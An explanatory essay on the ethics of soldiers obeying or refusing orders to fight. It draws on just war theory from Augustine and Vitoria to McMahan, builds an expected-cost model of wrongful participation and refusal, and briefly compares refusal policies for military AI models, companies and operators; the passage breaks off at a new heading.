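# Obeying or Refusing Orders to Fight: The Costs of Error for Soldiers and Military AI

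## What does it mean to obey or refuse as a general policy?

Whether a soldier should obey an order to go to war is one of the oldest questions in the ethics of war. It is hard because a soldier can err either by fighting in a war that ought not to be fought or by refusing to fight in one that ought to be. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to analyse information, propose targets and plan operations, and an AI system can obey or refuse an order much as a soldier can.

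In *Can Soldiers Be Expected to Know Whether Their War Is Just?*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan describes a soldier who enlisted voluntarily and then, with little warning, receives an order to fight thousands of miles from home. His country is in no danger. His government has given factual reasons for the war, but experts among his fellow citizens dispute them. He knows almost nothing about the place, except that most of the people he would be fighting live there.

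If a soldier fights in a just war, he may save innocent lives and add a little to a good cause. If he fights in an unjust war, he may kill people who have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, which is wrongful participation. If he refuses to fight in an unjust war, he avoids taking part in such killings. If he refuses to fight in a just war, he fails people he had a duty to protect, which is wrongful refusal. McMahan adds that someone else would probably take his place, so the consequences may differ little either way, although he still risks doing wrong himself. This point about replacement applies to one soldier among many, but it may not apply to a rule that a whole army follows.

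### Unjust wars and unlawful orders

Here, "a war" means what one side does. McMahan points out in *The Prevention of Unjust Wars* that the Second World War was neither just nor unjust as a whole, because it contained Britain's just war against Germany and Germany's unjust wars against Britain, the Soviet Union and others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists the traditional tests for going to war: a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality (the good achieved outweighs the harm) and last resort. A war is just if it has a morally sufficient cause and meets the other conditions, and unjust if it fails any of them.

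Other rules govern conduct during the fighting. Soldiers may deliberately attack only military objectives, must keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and must use the least harmful means that will work. An army can follow all of these rules in a war of conquest or break them in a war of self-defence.

Military law treats soldiers very differently on the two sides of this divide, and on conduct it sometimes requires them to disobey. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints the main American texts. Under the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, service members must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on the shipwrecked. They do not have to check the legality of every order, and may presume an order is lawful unless they know otherwise. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has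 a defence at trial unless he knew it was unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense would have known. This defence failed for Lieutenant William Calley, whom a court-martial convicted of premeditated murder for killings in the Vietnamese village of My Lai.

The limits of the duty to disobey unlawful orders are unclear. US military law does not exactly define an unlawful order, as Dan Maurer (2026) complained in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, and it sets no criminal penalty for merely failing to disobey one. A soldier who obeys is instead liable for any crime he then commits. In Italy, Article 51 of the penal code, quoted by Sergio (2026) in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful order*, makes a person who commits an offence on official orders liable along with the official who gave them. It exempts anyone who believed the order lawful through a mistake of fact, and anyone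 whom the law did not allow to question it.

An order to deploy to an unjust war may still be lawful. In *United States v. Johnson* (1967), three American soldiers who refused to travel to Vietnam argued that the war was illegal, and the U.S. Court of Military Appeals ruled against them. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to go to Iraq in 2006 on similar grounds. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, he could not present that defence because American courts treat the decision to send troops as a political question for the elected branches of government. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, conscience, religion and personal philosophy do not excuse disobeying a lawful order. Wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and a death sentence in time of war.

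Ordinary soldiers also do not face international charges merely for fighting in an unjust war. As McMahan notes, the crime of aggression in the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies only to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action. Soldiers who refuse to fight in such a war, however, may go to prison.

McMahan doubts that the two kinds of order differ as much as this treatment implies. For example, an order to fire on people who look like civilians can be about as hard for a soldier to judge as a war, if the officer insists that they are guerrillas with hidden weapons.

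### The policies

The soldier cannot tell which of the four outcomes he is heading for, so it makes sense to ask what rule he should choose before the order comes. A policy here is a rule for responding to orders to fight that someone adopts before knowing which wars will be just.

General deference is the policy of serving whenever the government orders it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover interviewed a man who stated the absolute version: "If you're British, you stand for Britain, whether it's right or wrong" (reprinted in McMahan). The moderate version, which the legal philosopher David Luban defends in *Knowing When Not to Fight* (2016), makes an exception for manifest injustice. Luban thinks that soldiers can seldom be expected to work out the facts behind a war, and that civilian control of the military gives them a general reason to deploy when ordered. But he also thinks they must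 not fight when the injustice is plain.

General refusal is the policy of not serving. The absolute version amounts to pacifism. The moderate version makes an exception when the soldier is convinced, by more than his government's word, that the war is just. McMahan's view is close to the moderate version. He holds that a soldier in real doubt should presume against fighting, and should commit himself only if he is confident that he can rebut that presumption. He allows that the presumption has less force in wars of national defence.

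Under case-by-case judgment, a soldier serves or refuses according to his own belief about each war. Refusing one war while remaining willing to serve in others is usually called selective refusal. Armies have been wary of it. For example, a US Army regulation quoted by a judge in *United States v. Walker* denied conscientious-objector status to serving soldiers whose request rested on "objection to a certain war".

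| Policy | War seems plainly unjust | Soldier is in doubt | War seems plainly just |
|---|---|---|---|
| General deference, absolute | Serve | Serve | Serve |
| General deference, moderate | Refuse | Serve | Serve |
| Case-by-case judgment | Refuse | Follow whichever way he leans | Serve |
| General refusal, moderate | Refuse | Refuse | Serve |
| General refusal, absolute | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

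The three policies between the extremes give the same answer for every war that looks clear. They differ over doubtful wars, which are the kind McMahan's soldier faces.

Some proposals fall between the rows. In *Fighting Unjust Wars*, Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that an order from a legitimate state acting in good faith creates a presumption in favour of obeying. The presumption no longer holds when the soldier justifiably believes, with enough confidence, that the state has made a mistake. How thoroughly he must investigate depends on how likely a mistake is and how grave the injustice would be. If little confidence is enough, Renzo's soldier behaves much like one who judges case by case, but if a lot is required, he behaves like Luban's.

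### Judging the policy, the act and the person

The fair way to judge a policy is by its results over all the orders it covers, not by its single worst result. A soldier cannot know in advance which orders his policy will fail on. If he could, he would make them exceptions.

Suppose, for illustration, that governments order their soldiers to fight in 100 wars, of which 60 are unjust and 40 are just. The base rate, meaning the share of ordered wars that are unjust before anyone examines a particular case, is 60%. Under absolute deference, soldiers' only mistakes are fighting in the 60 unjust wars, while under absolute refusal, their only mistakes are refusing to fight in the 40 just ones. Which policy is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. To count the mistakes under case-by-case judgment, we also need to know how well soldiers distinguish just wars from unjust ones.

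A policy that does well on this test will still sometimes give the wrong answer. In *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy*, Christopher Kutz (2025) draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority to explain why. If people generally act better by following an authority than by deciding everything for themselves, they have good reason to follow it even when it errs, though they may regret the result. This is easy to accept for a building code but much harder for war, where the errors kill innocent people.

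Kutz gives the example of Jose, a volunteer from a reasonably just state. Jose knows there is a public debate about his war, accepts his government's case, and kills while following the rules of combat. Years later, most jurists conclude that the war was plainly unjust and that much of the factual case for it was false or invented, and Jose agrees. Did he act wrongly, is he to blame, and was he following the right policy?

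A person can do something wrong without being to blame for it. The Open University's *The moral equality of combatants* gives the example of someone who hands over a drink without knowing that it is poisoned. That person is not to blame, but giving someone poison is still wrong. A blameless person may only have an excuse, so blamelessness does not show that the act was permissible.

Excuses also come in degrees. On McMahan's account, the strength of Jose's excuse would depend on how much confidence his evidence justified and how much was at stake. The same reasonable but false belief would excuse him more in a small war, where he is unlikely to see any fighting, than in one where he will kill many people and his side's victory would be a catastrophe.

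Jose may therefore have followed the best policy open to him, wronged the people he killed, and be partly excused. Kutz suspects that this position is still unstable. On a view like Renzo's, Jose has to accept that he was justified in killing in an unjustified war, even as he comes to see that he could have found evidence of the injustice. There is less tension if "justified" applies only to the policy, since Jose's policy could be sound even though it led him to do wrong on this occasion. Whether anyone should punish him is a separate question, and Kutz also treats it as one.

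### The traditional and revisionist views

Not everyone agrees that Jose did wrong. On the traditional view, which Michael Walzer set out in *Just and Unjust Wars* in 1977, soldiers on both sides may fight and kill one another so long as they keep to the rules of conduct, and the leaders who chose the war are responsible for it. On the revisionist view, which McMahan and Cécile Fabre defend, no order can take away an innocent person's right to life, so soldiers on the unjust side act wrongly even when they fight by the rules. McMahan objects that if the traditional view is right, Hitler's order to invade Poland was enough to make it permissible for German soldiers to kill Polish ones.

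Traditionalists and revisionists disagree partly about which question to answer. Many traditionalists ask what rules should govern war, given how states and soldiers behave, while revisionists tend to ask what a particular soldier ought to do now. This helps explain why most revisionists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would leave the present laws of war largely as they are. David Estlund takes a position in between in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, arguing that soldiers can have a duty to obey even when the war is unjust, but only under demanding conditions that many declarations of war have failed to meet.

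The choice between policies matters to both traditionalists and revisionists. A traditionalist who thinks Jose did nothing wrong can still object to the deaths in his war and prefer a policy under which fewer such wars are fought. For the revisionist, a soldier who fights in such a war also commits a wrong by taking part.

### Where an AI refusal comes from

Some military AI systems do analysis, such as summarising intercepted messages or sorting satellite images. Others propose or rank targets, or help plan anything from supply routes to whole operations. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision, and they are the only systems that replace the soldier who fires. The rest do something closer to staff work, one or more steps removed from the killing. It may not even be clear from a request to translate a document which war the translation is for.

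A refusal can come from the model, the company or the human operator. Developers can train a model to decline certain requests. The model then decides on each request separately, using the information in the request and its setting. The company's terms of use or contract may rule out a kind of work or a customer before anyone makes a request. The operator can decline to use the system or to act on its output. An operator serving in the military is in Jose's position and faces the same legal risks.

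The same policies can apply to the company, the model and the operator. A company that supplies its government for any lawful purpose has in effect chosen general deference, and one that forbids all military use has chosen general refusal. A model that considers whether each operation is just before helping with it follows a policy of case-by-case judgment. The three may disagree. A company may sign a contract for work that its model then declines to do, and an operator may do that work by hand.

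## How did early just war writers settle the soldier's doubt?

Christian theologians and lawyers argued for more than a thousand years about what a soldier should do when he doubts the justice of a war. They agreed that he must not fight if he is sure the war is unjust. Most also thought he should obey if he is unsure, which is the moderate version of general deference, but a minority thought he should stay out. Eventually both camps appealed to the maxim that a person in doubt should take the safer course, but drew opposite conclusions.

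### Augustine's rule and Adrian's objection

Augustine, the bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, gave later writers their starting point around the year 400, in a book against the Manichaean teacher Faustus. He wrote that a good man may fight at the command of even a godless king if he is certain that the order does not break God's law, or if he is unsure whether it does. A wicked order may make the king guilty, he argued, but the soldier remains innocent because he has a duty to serve. In *The City of God*, Augustine went further, writing that a soldier who kills on lawful authority is not a murderer, and that one who refuses is guilty of deserting and despising that authority. The Dutch jurist Hugo de Groot, better known as Grotius, included both passages in *De iure belli ac pacis* (1625) but had doubts about their implications.

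Augustine's soldier only has to recognise an order that plainly breaks God's law, and sometimes he can do that from the order alone. Grotius repeats a story from Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, about Christian soldiers under Julian, an emperor who had abandoned Christianity. They obeyed Julian's orders to defend the state but refused his orders to take up arms against Christians. Soldiers can seldom recognise an unjust war so easily, because its injustice usually depends on the facts of a distant quarrel.

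The rule also settles only who bears the guilt for an unjust war. A soldier can be innocent in Augustine's sense and still kill innocent people, and an army of such soldiers could fight many unjust wars.

Adrian of Utrecht, a theologian who became pope in 1522, took the opposite view of doubt. Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican at Salamanca who lectured on the law of war in 1539, reports Adrian's argument in *On the Indians, or on the Law of War* in order to attack it. By his account, Adrian held that a subject who doubts whether a war has a sufficient cause may not serve in it, even if his prince commands him to, because he would risk mortal sin, meaning sin grave enough to deprive him of salvation. Adrian cited St Paul's line "whatever is not of faith is sin", which theologians took to condemn acting with an undecided conscience as well as acting against a settled one.

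This is the moderate version of general refusal described earlier. Schwartz (2019), in *Conscientious Objection in War*, describes it as a strong duty not to fight while in doubt, in which conscience overrides obedience. The soldier needs to know even less than under Augustine's rule, since he only has to notice that he is unsure. If the danger is to his own soul, it also does not matter how much influence he has or whether another man would take his place.

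But Adrian considers only the danger of fighting wrongly. A doubtful soldier who stays home risks refusing wrongly, which may also be a grave sin.

### Who has to look into the cause?

Vitoria began by arguing that a subject convinced that a war is unjust must not serve in it, because nobody can authorise the killing of an innocent person, and in an unjust war the enemy are innocent. A prince cannot lawfully order his soldiers to kill innocent citizens, so he cannot order them to kill innocent foreigners either.

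This holds even if the soldier's conviction is wrong, so a man who mistakenly believes that his country's defensive war is unjust must refuse to fight in it. Vitoria accepted some wrongful refusals rather than make people act against their consciences, perhaps because he expected few ordinary subjects to reach such a conviction.

Vitoria expected much more of rulers and their advisers than of ordinary soldiers. A prince's belief that his cause is just is not always enough, since princes nearly always believe that. The prince must examine the matter with great care and listen to those who oppose the war. Everyone in his council must examine it too, because they could prevent an unjust war and share the blame if they let it happen through neglect. Vitoria thought a king could not judge such a question alone, and wanted many wise and upright people to judge it.

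Ordinary subjects have no such duty and may rely on their betters. Vitoria's reasons for this are not equally good.

One reason is that a state cannot explain every decision to every member of the public, and would be unwise to try. A sixteenth-century foot soldier probably did depend on his rulers for nearly everything he knew about a foreign quarrel. McMahan's soldier is better placed because he can hear experts dispute his government's case. Either way, this reason shows only that the state need not brief each soldier, not that he may ignore evidence he already has.

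Vitoria also argued that it would be futile for men of the lower classes to inquire into whether a war was just, because nobody would listen to them and they could not stop it even if they saw that it was unjust. This is hard to reconcile with what he had just said about a soldier convinced that a war is unjust, who must refuse to fight even though his refusal won't stop it. That soldier refuses so that he does not kill innocent people himself. A soldier still in doubt has the same reason to find out whether he would be killing innocent people, however little influence he has over the war.

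Vitoria's remaining reason is that, for people of this rank, public counsel and public authority are proof enough that a war is just, unless the contrary is quite certain. The strength of this proof depends entirely on the quality of the council. Vitoria held that a war cannot be just on both sides; at most, honest ignorance can excuse one side. But both armies may have gone to war after public counsel and on public authority, so at least one of them would have had this proof for an unjust war. He accepted a related consequence, that soldiers on both sides may be acting lawfully when they fight each other.

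The permission to trust one's rulers has a limit. Sometimes the signs of injustice are so strong that ignorance does not excuse even a common soldier, because he may have chosen not to look. Vitoria argued that if honest obedience excused everyone, it would excuse even the soldiers who crucified Christ on Pilate's order.

### Why Vitoria's doubtful soldier fights

Real doubt, where there are plausible reasons on both sides, falls between conviction and trust. Vitoria held princes to a strict rule in such cases. If the King of France lawfully holds Burgundy and it is uncertain whether he has a right to it, the Emperor may not try to take it by force while the doubt remains. Vitoria reasoned that no judge would evict a possessor on a doubtful claim, so a prince judging his own cause should not either.

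Subjects with the same doubt, however, must follow their prince in a defensive war, and Vitoria applied this to offensive wars as well. So if the Emperor and his soldier are equally unsure about Burgundy, the Emperor may not attack, but the soldier may still join the attack if the Emperor orders it. This is less strange if the soldier can assume that the Emperor resolved his own doubts before giving the order, though it offers the soldier little reassurance if the Emperor did not.

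The main argument, as Vitoria put it, is that people ought to take the safer course in doubtful matters. Subjects who refuse to fight whenever they are in doubt risk betraying their state to the enemy, which he called "a much more serious thing than fighting against the enemy despite a doubt". A state that could fight only after satisfying every soldier would be in grave peril. McMahan disputes how much states would lose this way.

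Even on its own terms, the argument makes an assumption about the subject's influence that does not fit the earlier one. One man cannot betray a state by staying at home, just as he cannot stop a war that way. The state is in danger only if many men refuse. Vitoria therefore treated the subject as a single powerless man when asking whether he should investigate, and as one of many when asking whether he may refuse. Both descriptions can be true, but if refusals could be numerous enough to lose a just war, they could also be numerous enough to stop an unjust one. A fair account of the policy would include that benefit, but Vitoria's does not.

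The risk of betrayal is also much larger when the enemy is invading than when the soldier's own prince is attacking. If soldiers refuse to join an expedition against Burgundy, the Emperor may fail to gain a province, but his own subjects need not fall into enemy hands.

### The executioner and the two doubts

Vitoria compared the soldier to a lictor, the attendant who carried out a Roman magistrate's sentences. A lictor has to enforce the judge's decree even if he doubts that it is just. If every lictor reopened the case, no sentence would be final. Vitoria thought the soldier can likewise carry out his prince's decision without being convinced that it was right.

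The comparison works only so far as the prince resembles a judge. A judge normally hears both parties, has authority over both, and gains nothing from the verdict, whereas a prince deciding on war usually hears only his own side and stands to gain a good deal. Vitoria acknowledged that princes are judges in their own cases, because they have no superior. He also held that a prince waging a just war acts as a kind of judge over the enemy who wronged him. But that authority depends on the war being just, which is what the soldier doubts, so he cannot use it to settle his doubt.

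Vitoria also used the lictor to answer Adrian's point about conscience, and this argument was stronger. He agreed that nobody may act when his conscience doubts that the act is permissible. But he distinguished doubting whether the war is just from doubting whether one ought to serve in it. The lictor may doubt that the sentence is just and still be certain that he must carry it out. In another of Vitoria's examples, a man may be unsure whether his marriage is valid but sure that he still owes his wife the duties of a husband. Vitoria added that it is no use telling such people to settle the underlying question first, because they often cannot.

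The distinction seems right, and it defeats Adrian's argument as Vitoria reports it. A soldier can doubt whether the war is just and still be certain about what he should do. But he could as easily be certain that he should stay at home, so to show that he should fight, Vitoria still needed the claim that fighting is the safer course.

### Suárez and a modern defence

The Jesuit theologian Francisco Suárez reached much the same conclusion in his account of the conditions of a just war, part of a 1621 work on faith, hope and charity. In *Selections from Three Works*, Suárez set different standards of certainty for rulers, their leading men and common soldiers. Common soldiers need not investigate, and may go when summoned unless it is clear to them that the war is unjust. Suárez mainly has in mind a soldier who doubts because he has no strong reason either way. Suárez thinks it safer for that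 soldier to obey, since the prince has lawful authority over him.

A soldier who has heard a strong case against the war has reasons to think it unjust, so an argument for obeying in plain ignorance does not automatically cover him. Grotius would later single out this kind of soldier.

The position still has defenders. Feser (2026), in *Just war doctrine and the duties of soldiers*, argues that most soldiers know neither the details of just war theory nor the facts needed to apply it. He says they have a general duty to obey, and he thinks no army could function if each soldier could opt out of any war he judged unjust. He concludes that soldiers should presume a war is just even if they have doubts, and that if it is unjust, the moral guilt belongs to the authorities who started it.

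Feser follows Suárez in concentrating on just cause, because soldiers are badly placed to judge a government's intentions or its chances of success. He thinks an American soldier with doubts about the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait should have obeyed, since its aim was legitimate in itself. But he thinks soldiers could legitimately refuse to take Greenland from Denmark by force, because that would be theft and any killing involved would be murder. This focus on just cause makes the soldier's task more manageable, but it can lead soldiers to fight in wars that are unjust for other reasons. For example, a war for a good cause with no real prospect of success would pass Feser's test for soldiers, although it fails one of the traditional conditions for a just war.

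His requirements for governments are much stricter. Before going to war, they must have what he calls moral certainty, which is less than mathematical proof but more than mere probability. Feser compares them to a hunter, who must not fire into a bush unless he is sure nobody is behind it. In a war, however, the government gives the order and the soldier fires. The soldier can rely on his government's certainty only if it is justified, and he usually has no way to check.

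### Disobedience as the lesser evil

Grotius agreed with other writers that subjects ordered to take the field should "altogether refrain" if the injustice of the cause is clear to them (*On just causes for war*, translated by Neff, 2013). He reported that most writers favoured obedience in cases of doubt, and he accepted their distinction between doubting a proposition and doubting what to do about it. But he used that distinction to argue against them that a man who is unsure about the war should choose the safer side when he acts, which is to abstain from war.

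Grotius argued that disobedience is by nature a lesser evil than killing people, especially many innocent people. He added that if the war is unjust, refusing to fight in it is not disobedience at all, so a soldier risks doing wrong by refusing only if the war is just. He thought Adrian had reached the right answer but had not given the best argument for it.

Grotius also answered the claim that states cannot explain themselves. A government may have good reason to hide what makes it think a war is wise, such as its plans or the state of its finances, but he held that its reasons for thinking the war just ought to be clear enough to state openly. He pointed out that declarations of war used to give the cause so that the whole human race could judge it. On this view, a soldier who hears no convincing justification has some reason to doubt that the war is just, because a government with a just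 cause could show it to him. This is probably too optimistic where the cause depends on secret intelligence, such as evidence that a neighbour is about to attack. It is more plausible for a war over territory or an unpaid debt.

Grotius had less respect than Vitoria for the obedient executioner. He thought that even an executioner should probably know enough about the case, from attending the trial or hearing a confession, to be satisfied that the condemned man deserves to die. He believed the Hebrew law requiring witnesses to throw the first stones had the same purpose. A soldier who followed this example would need some independent grounds for believing that his war was just.

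Grotius wrote that Adrian's view deserves to be followed above all when a subject has plausible arguments that incline him to think the war unjust, particularly if the war is an attack on others rather than a defence of his own people. If the state cannot satisfy its doubters, he thought, a good ruler should tax them more heavily instead of making them fight, especially since others will be willing to serve. This relies on replaceability, meaning that someone else will do what the refuser declines to do. It lets the state defend itself in a just war and keeps the doubter from fighting in an unjust one. But it does nothing for the victims of the unjust war, which other soldiers still fight and the doubter's taxes help fund.

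Grotius allowed one kind of fighting even in a manifestly unjust war: innocent subjects may defend themselves against an enemy who comes intending to kill them when he could spare them. Feser claims more broadly that once an unjust war has begun, a soldier may protect his country and comrades, as a son may protect a father who has foolishly picked a fight. But a soldier who protects his comrades while they advance is usually helping them to win, unlike a son who pulls his father out of a fight.

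### The safer course, and a way around it

Vitoria and Grotius both say that the doubtful soldier should take the safer course, but they disagree about which mistake is worse. Neither made the comparison quite fairly. Vitoria compared the worst result of refusing, a state betrayed to its enemies, with the mere act of fighting while in doubt. He should have compared it with the worst result of fighting, the killing of many innocent people. Grotius weighed those killings only against disobedience, though refusing to fight in a just war may also leave innocent people to be killed or conquered.

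Moral theologians came to call the approach behind both arguments tutiorism, from the Latin *tutior*, "safer". A tutiorist who is unsure whether an act is wrong takes the option that carries less danger of sin, even if there is a good case for the other. This rule is easy to apply to Feser's hunter, who loses only a deer by holding his fire, but hard to apply to the soldier, who may commit a serious wrong either way. He has to rank the two wrongs to know which option is safer, and tutiorism does not supply that ranking. Schwartz finds tutiorist arguments for obedience in Vitoria and his fellow Dominican Domingo de Soto, while Grotius's argument for abstaining has the same form.

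Strict tutiorism also takes little account of likelihood. It could require a soldier to refuse over a small chance that the war is unjust if killing innocents is the graver sin, or to serve over a small chance that it is just if abandoning the state is graver. Grotius avoided this extreme by giving Adrian's view more weight when the soldier leans towards thinking the war unjust.

Later theologians had another method, called probabilism, which allows a person to act on a "probable" opinion. Here "probable" means having solid support from good arguments or respected authorities, even if the opposite opinion has more support and is more likely to be true. The soldier then only has to ask whether there is a respectable case for what he proposes to do, rather than decide which error is worse.

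In a disputed war, there is often a respectable case for both obeying and refusing. Schwartz shows that the Jesuit Gabriel Vázquez used probabilism to defend obedience, while Castro Palao and Juan Sánchez used it to defend disobedience. The latter two held that if it is a probable opinion that a soldier may refuse, any presumed duty to obey disappears. Adrian thought a soldier in doubt had a duty to refuse, but on Schwartz's account the probabilists helped turn that duty into a right, which the soldier could choose whether to use.

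Probabilism requires the soldier to establish only that competent people hold a view and have good reasons for it, not what actually happened in a distant country. McMahan's soldier could easily meet that standard for refusing by pointing to the dissenting experts, and if the government has serious experts of its own, he could meet it for serving too. Two soldiers in the same unit could then make opposite choices about the same war, and a probabilist would object to neither, although one would be fighting in an unjust war or the other would be refusing to fight in a just one.

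## How do error rates and costs decide between the policies?

Vitoria and Grotius each argued that one of the soldier's mistakes was worse than the other, but neither asked how often soldiers would make each one. Frequency matters as well as severity, because a policy that often leads to a lesser wrong can do more harm than one that occasionally leads to a graver wrong. Simple algebra can combine the two to show what someone would have to believe about wars and soldiers to prefer each policy.

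### The model

Suppose a soldier chooses a policy before he receives any orders. To compare the policies, he needs five quantities:

- q, the base rate of unjust wars
- W, the cost of one wrongful participation
- R, the cost of one wrongful refusal
- h, the chance that he refuses an unjust war if he follows his own judgment
- f, the chance that he refuses a just war if he follows his own judgment

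The cost W is how much morally worse it is to fight in an unjust war than to refuse, and the cost R is how much morally worse it is to refuse to fight in a just war than to fight in it. R therefore covers only the harm that the refusal adds. If another soldier would replace the one who refuses and fight equally well, R may be small even though losing the war would be a disaster. McMahan similarly describes the stakes as the moral difference between the two ways the soldier can go wrong.

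A perfect judge would have h = 1 and f = 0. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would have h = f = 0.5.

Each absolute policy leads to only one kind of mistake, but case-by-case judgment can lead to both. The soldier fights in the unjust wars that he fails to recognise, which are a share 1 − h of them, and refuses a share f of the just ones. His average cost per order is then:

| Policy | Expected cost per order |
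|---|---|
| Absolute deference | qW |
| Absolute refusal | (1 − q)R |
| Case-by-case judgment | q(1 − h)W + (1 − q)fR |

### Where the policies break even

Compared with deference, judgment keeps the soldier out of some unjust wars, which saves qhW. It also leads him to refuse some just ones, which costs (1 − q)fR. Judgment is therefore better than deference when the saving is larger than the cost, or

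R/W < qh / ((1 − q)f).

Compared with absolute refusal, judgment lets the soldier fight in most just wars, which saves (1 − q)(1 − f)R, but it also takes him into the unjust wars he fails to recognise, which costs q(1 − h)W. So judgment is better than refusal when

R/W > q(1 − h) / ((1 − q)(1 − f)).

These conditions depend only on the ratio R/W, so we can apply them by estimating roughly how many times worse one wrong is than the other, without saying how bad either is in absolute terms.

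In this example, the soldier faces the same 100 invented wars, 60 of them unjust. He recognises 15% of the unjust wars (h = 0.15) and wrongly refuses to fight in 2% of the just ones (f = 0.02). The table shows the number of mistakes he makes and their total cost for three possible values of R, in units of W.

| Policy | Wrongful participations | Wrongful refusals | Cost if R = W | Cost if R = 5W | Cost if R = 20W |
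|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute deference | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Case-by-case judgment | 51 | 0.8 | 51.8 | 55 | 67 |
| Absolute refusal | 0 | 40 | 40 | 200 | 800 |

Absolute refusal is best if R/W is below about 1.3, judgment is best between about 1.3 and 11.25, and deference is best above 11.25. On these numbers, someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should favour absolute refusal, because unjust wars outnumber just ones and the soldier seldom recognises an unjust war. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as wrongly fighting should favour judgment.

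Relying on his own judgment can be the soldier's best policy even though he misses 51 of the 60 unjust wars, because he hardly ever refuses a just one and so nearly all his refusals are correct. The result is very sensitive to how often he refuses just wars. If he wrongly refused 10% of them instead of 2%, judgment would be best only for ratios between about 1.4 and 2.25. At 15%, he would refuse just and unjust wars at the same rate, and judgment would never be the best policy.

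Judgment also improves only modestly on deference. The soldier still serves in about 90 of the 100 wars and avoids at most 9 of the 60 in which fighting is wrong.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in a more general form. The economist Ronald Heiner proposed a "reliability condition" for when people should allow themselves an extra option. As Living Economics summarises it, the expected gain from choosing the action when it is right must exceed the expected loss from choosing it when it is wrong. For the soldier, the extra option is refusal, and the condition becomes

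h/f > (R/W) × (1 − q)/q.

In the example, h/f is 7.5, which again gives a limit of 11.25 for R/W. So a person can be better off without an option that would sometimes be right, if he would use it wrongly too often. This is the best argument for absolute deference, and it does not depend on governments always being right.

### When the enemy is visibly invading

The 60% base rate is meant to cover all ordered wars, but a soldier who sees foreign troops crossing his own border has better information. Suppose that only 5% of wars that begin this way, another invented figure, are unjust on the invaded country's side. The figure is above zero because resisting an invasion can be wrong. McMahan gives the example of a government that violates its own citizens' rights on a large scale and fights off a justified intervention meant to stop the violations.

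Of 100 such orders, 5 are to fight in unjust wars and 95 in just ones. If h and f stay the same, a soldier who follows his own judgment avoids 0.75 wrongful participations on average and commits 1.9 wrongful refusals. Deference now beats judgment if R/W exceeds about 0.39, so even someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is only half as bad as a wrongful participation should prefer deference. Absolute refusal is best only if R/W is below about 0.05.

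A soldier can therefore reasonably defer to his government when it orders him to resist an invasion but judge for himself when it orders him to fight abroad, without changing how much he values obedience or life. For instance, if R/W is 5, judging for himself is best in the first example and deferring is best in the second.

This comparison assumes that the soldier is as likely to be wrong about an invasion as about a distant war. That is probably too pessimistic, because McMahan thinks that just wars of national defence are almost always obviously just. If the soldier wrongly refused to fight in only 0.2% of them, the break-even point between judgment and deference would rise to about 3.9. But a wrongful refusal may be much worse in an invasion, when the people he fails to protect are nearby.

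A policy can differ by type of war only if soldiers can recognise the type without first working out whether the war is just. They can do this when troops cross an undisputed border. They may not be able to in a war over disputed territory, since each side may think it is defending its own land. A government that knows its soldiers defer in defensive wars also has a reason to describe its other wars as defensive.

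### How sure should the soldier be?

So far the soldier has followed a fixed habit of judgment. But he can also be more or less sure about a particular war. Let p be the probability, given everything he knows, that this war is unjust. If he serves, the expected cost is pW, and if he refuses, it is (1 − p)R. He should therefore refuse when

p > R / (R + W).

If refusing to fight in a just war is as bad as fighting in an unjust one, a soldier should refuse whenever the war is more likely unjust than just. If wrongly refusing is nine times as bad as wrongly fighting, he should refuse only when he is more than 90% sure that the war is unjust. If wrongly fighting is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing, he should fight only when he is at least 90% sure that the war is just.

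The moderate policies correspond to different thresholds of this kind. Luban's soldier, who refuses only when the injustice is manifest, has a high threshold for refusing. McMahan's soldier, who must be confident before he fights, has a low one. Plain case-by-case judgment puts the threshold at 50%. People who defend these policies may disagree about W and R even if they agree on every fact about the war.

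The threshold also explains the break-even points. In the first example, the soldier judges about 10 of the 100 wars unjust, and 92% of those really are. He judges the other 90 just, but 57% of those are unjust too. When R/W is above 11.25, he needs to be more than 92% sure that a war is unjust before refusing. His verdict never makes him that sure, so he may as well defer. When R/W is below 1.3, a 57% chance that a war is unjust is enough reason to refuse, so he should refuse even the wars he judges just.

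McMahan reaches a similar conclusion about belief without using numbers. He argues that soldiers should distrust their sense that a war is just but be readier to trust their sense that it is unjust, partly because people are strongly inclined to believe that their own side is right. The figures of 92% and 57% show how large the difference can be. In the invasion example, however, only 28% of the wars that the soldier judges unjust are unjust, so he should doubt his objections even though his skill is the same.

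Changing the threshold also changes h and f, because a soldier who refuses on weaker evidence will refuse more unjust wars and more just ones. Suppose such a soldier refuses 40% of unjust wars and 15% of just ones (these numbers are also invented). Over 100 orders at the 60% base rate, he wrongly participates 15 fewer times than the original soldier and wrongly refuses 5.2 more times. That is an improvement if R/W is below about 2.9. So "judging for oneself" covers a range of policies, and arguments for one of them may not support the others.

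McMahan's view that higher stakes call for more confidence only partly fits the model. Doubling both W and R doesn't change the threshold, because their ratio stays the same. But it doubles the value of avoiding a mistake, so the soldier has more reason to investigate before deciding. Vitoria held that common soldiers had no duty to look into the cause, but under this model they would have needed some excuse for ignoring evidence that was easy to get.

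The threshold has to apply to the war as a whole, because a large risk can be divided into small ones. In *Duty and Doubt*, the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines a firefighter who plans a controlled burn and may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1%. The firefighter could divide "the weather turns bad" into precise wind speeds and temperatures until each was unlikely enough to ignore. A soldier can make the same mistake with the six traditional conditions for a just war. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that the war fails each one, and these doubts are independent, no single condition looks like a serious worry, but the chance that the war fails at least one, and is therefore unjust, is about 47%.

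### The same trade-off in court

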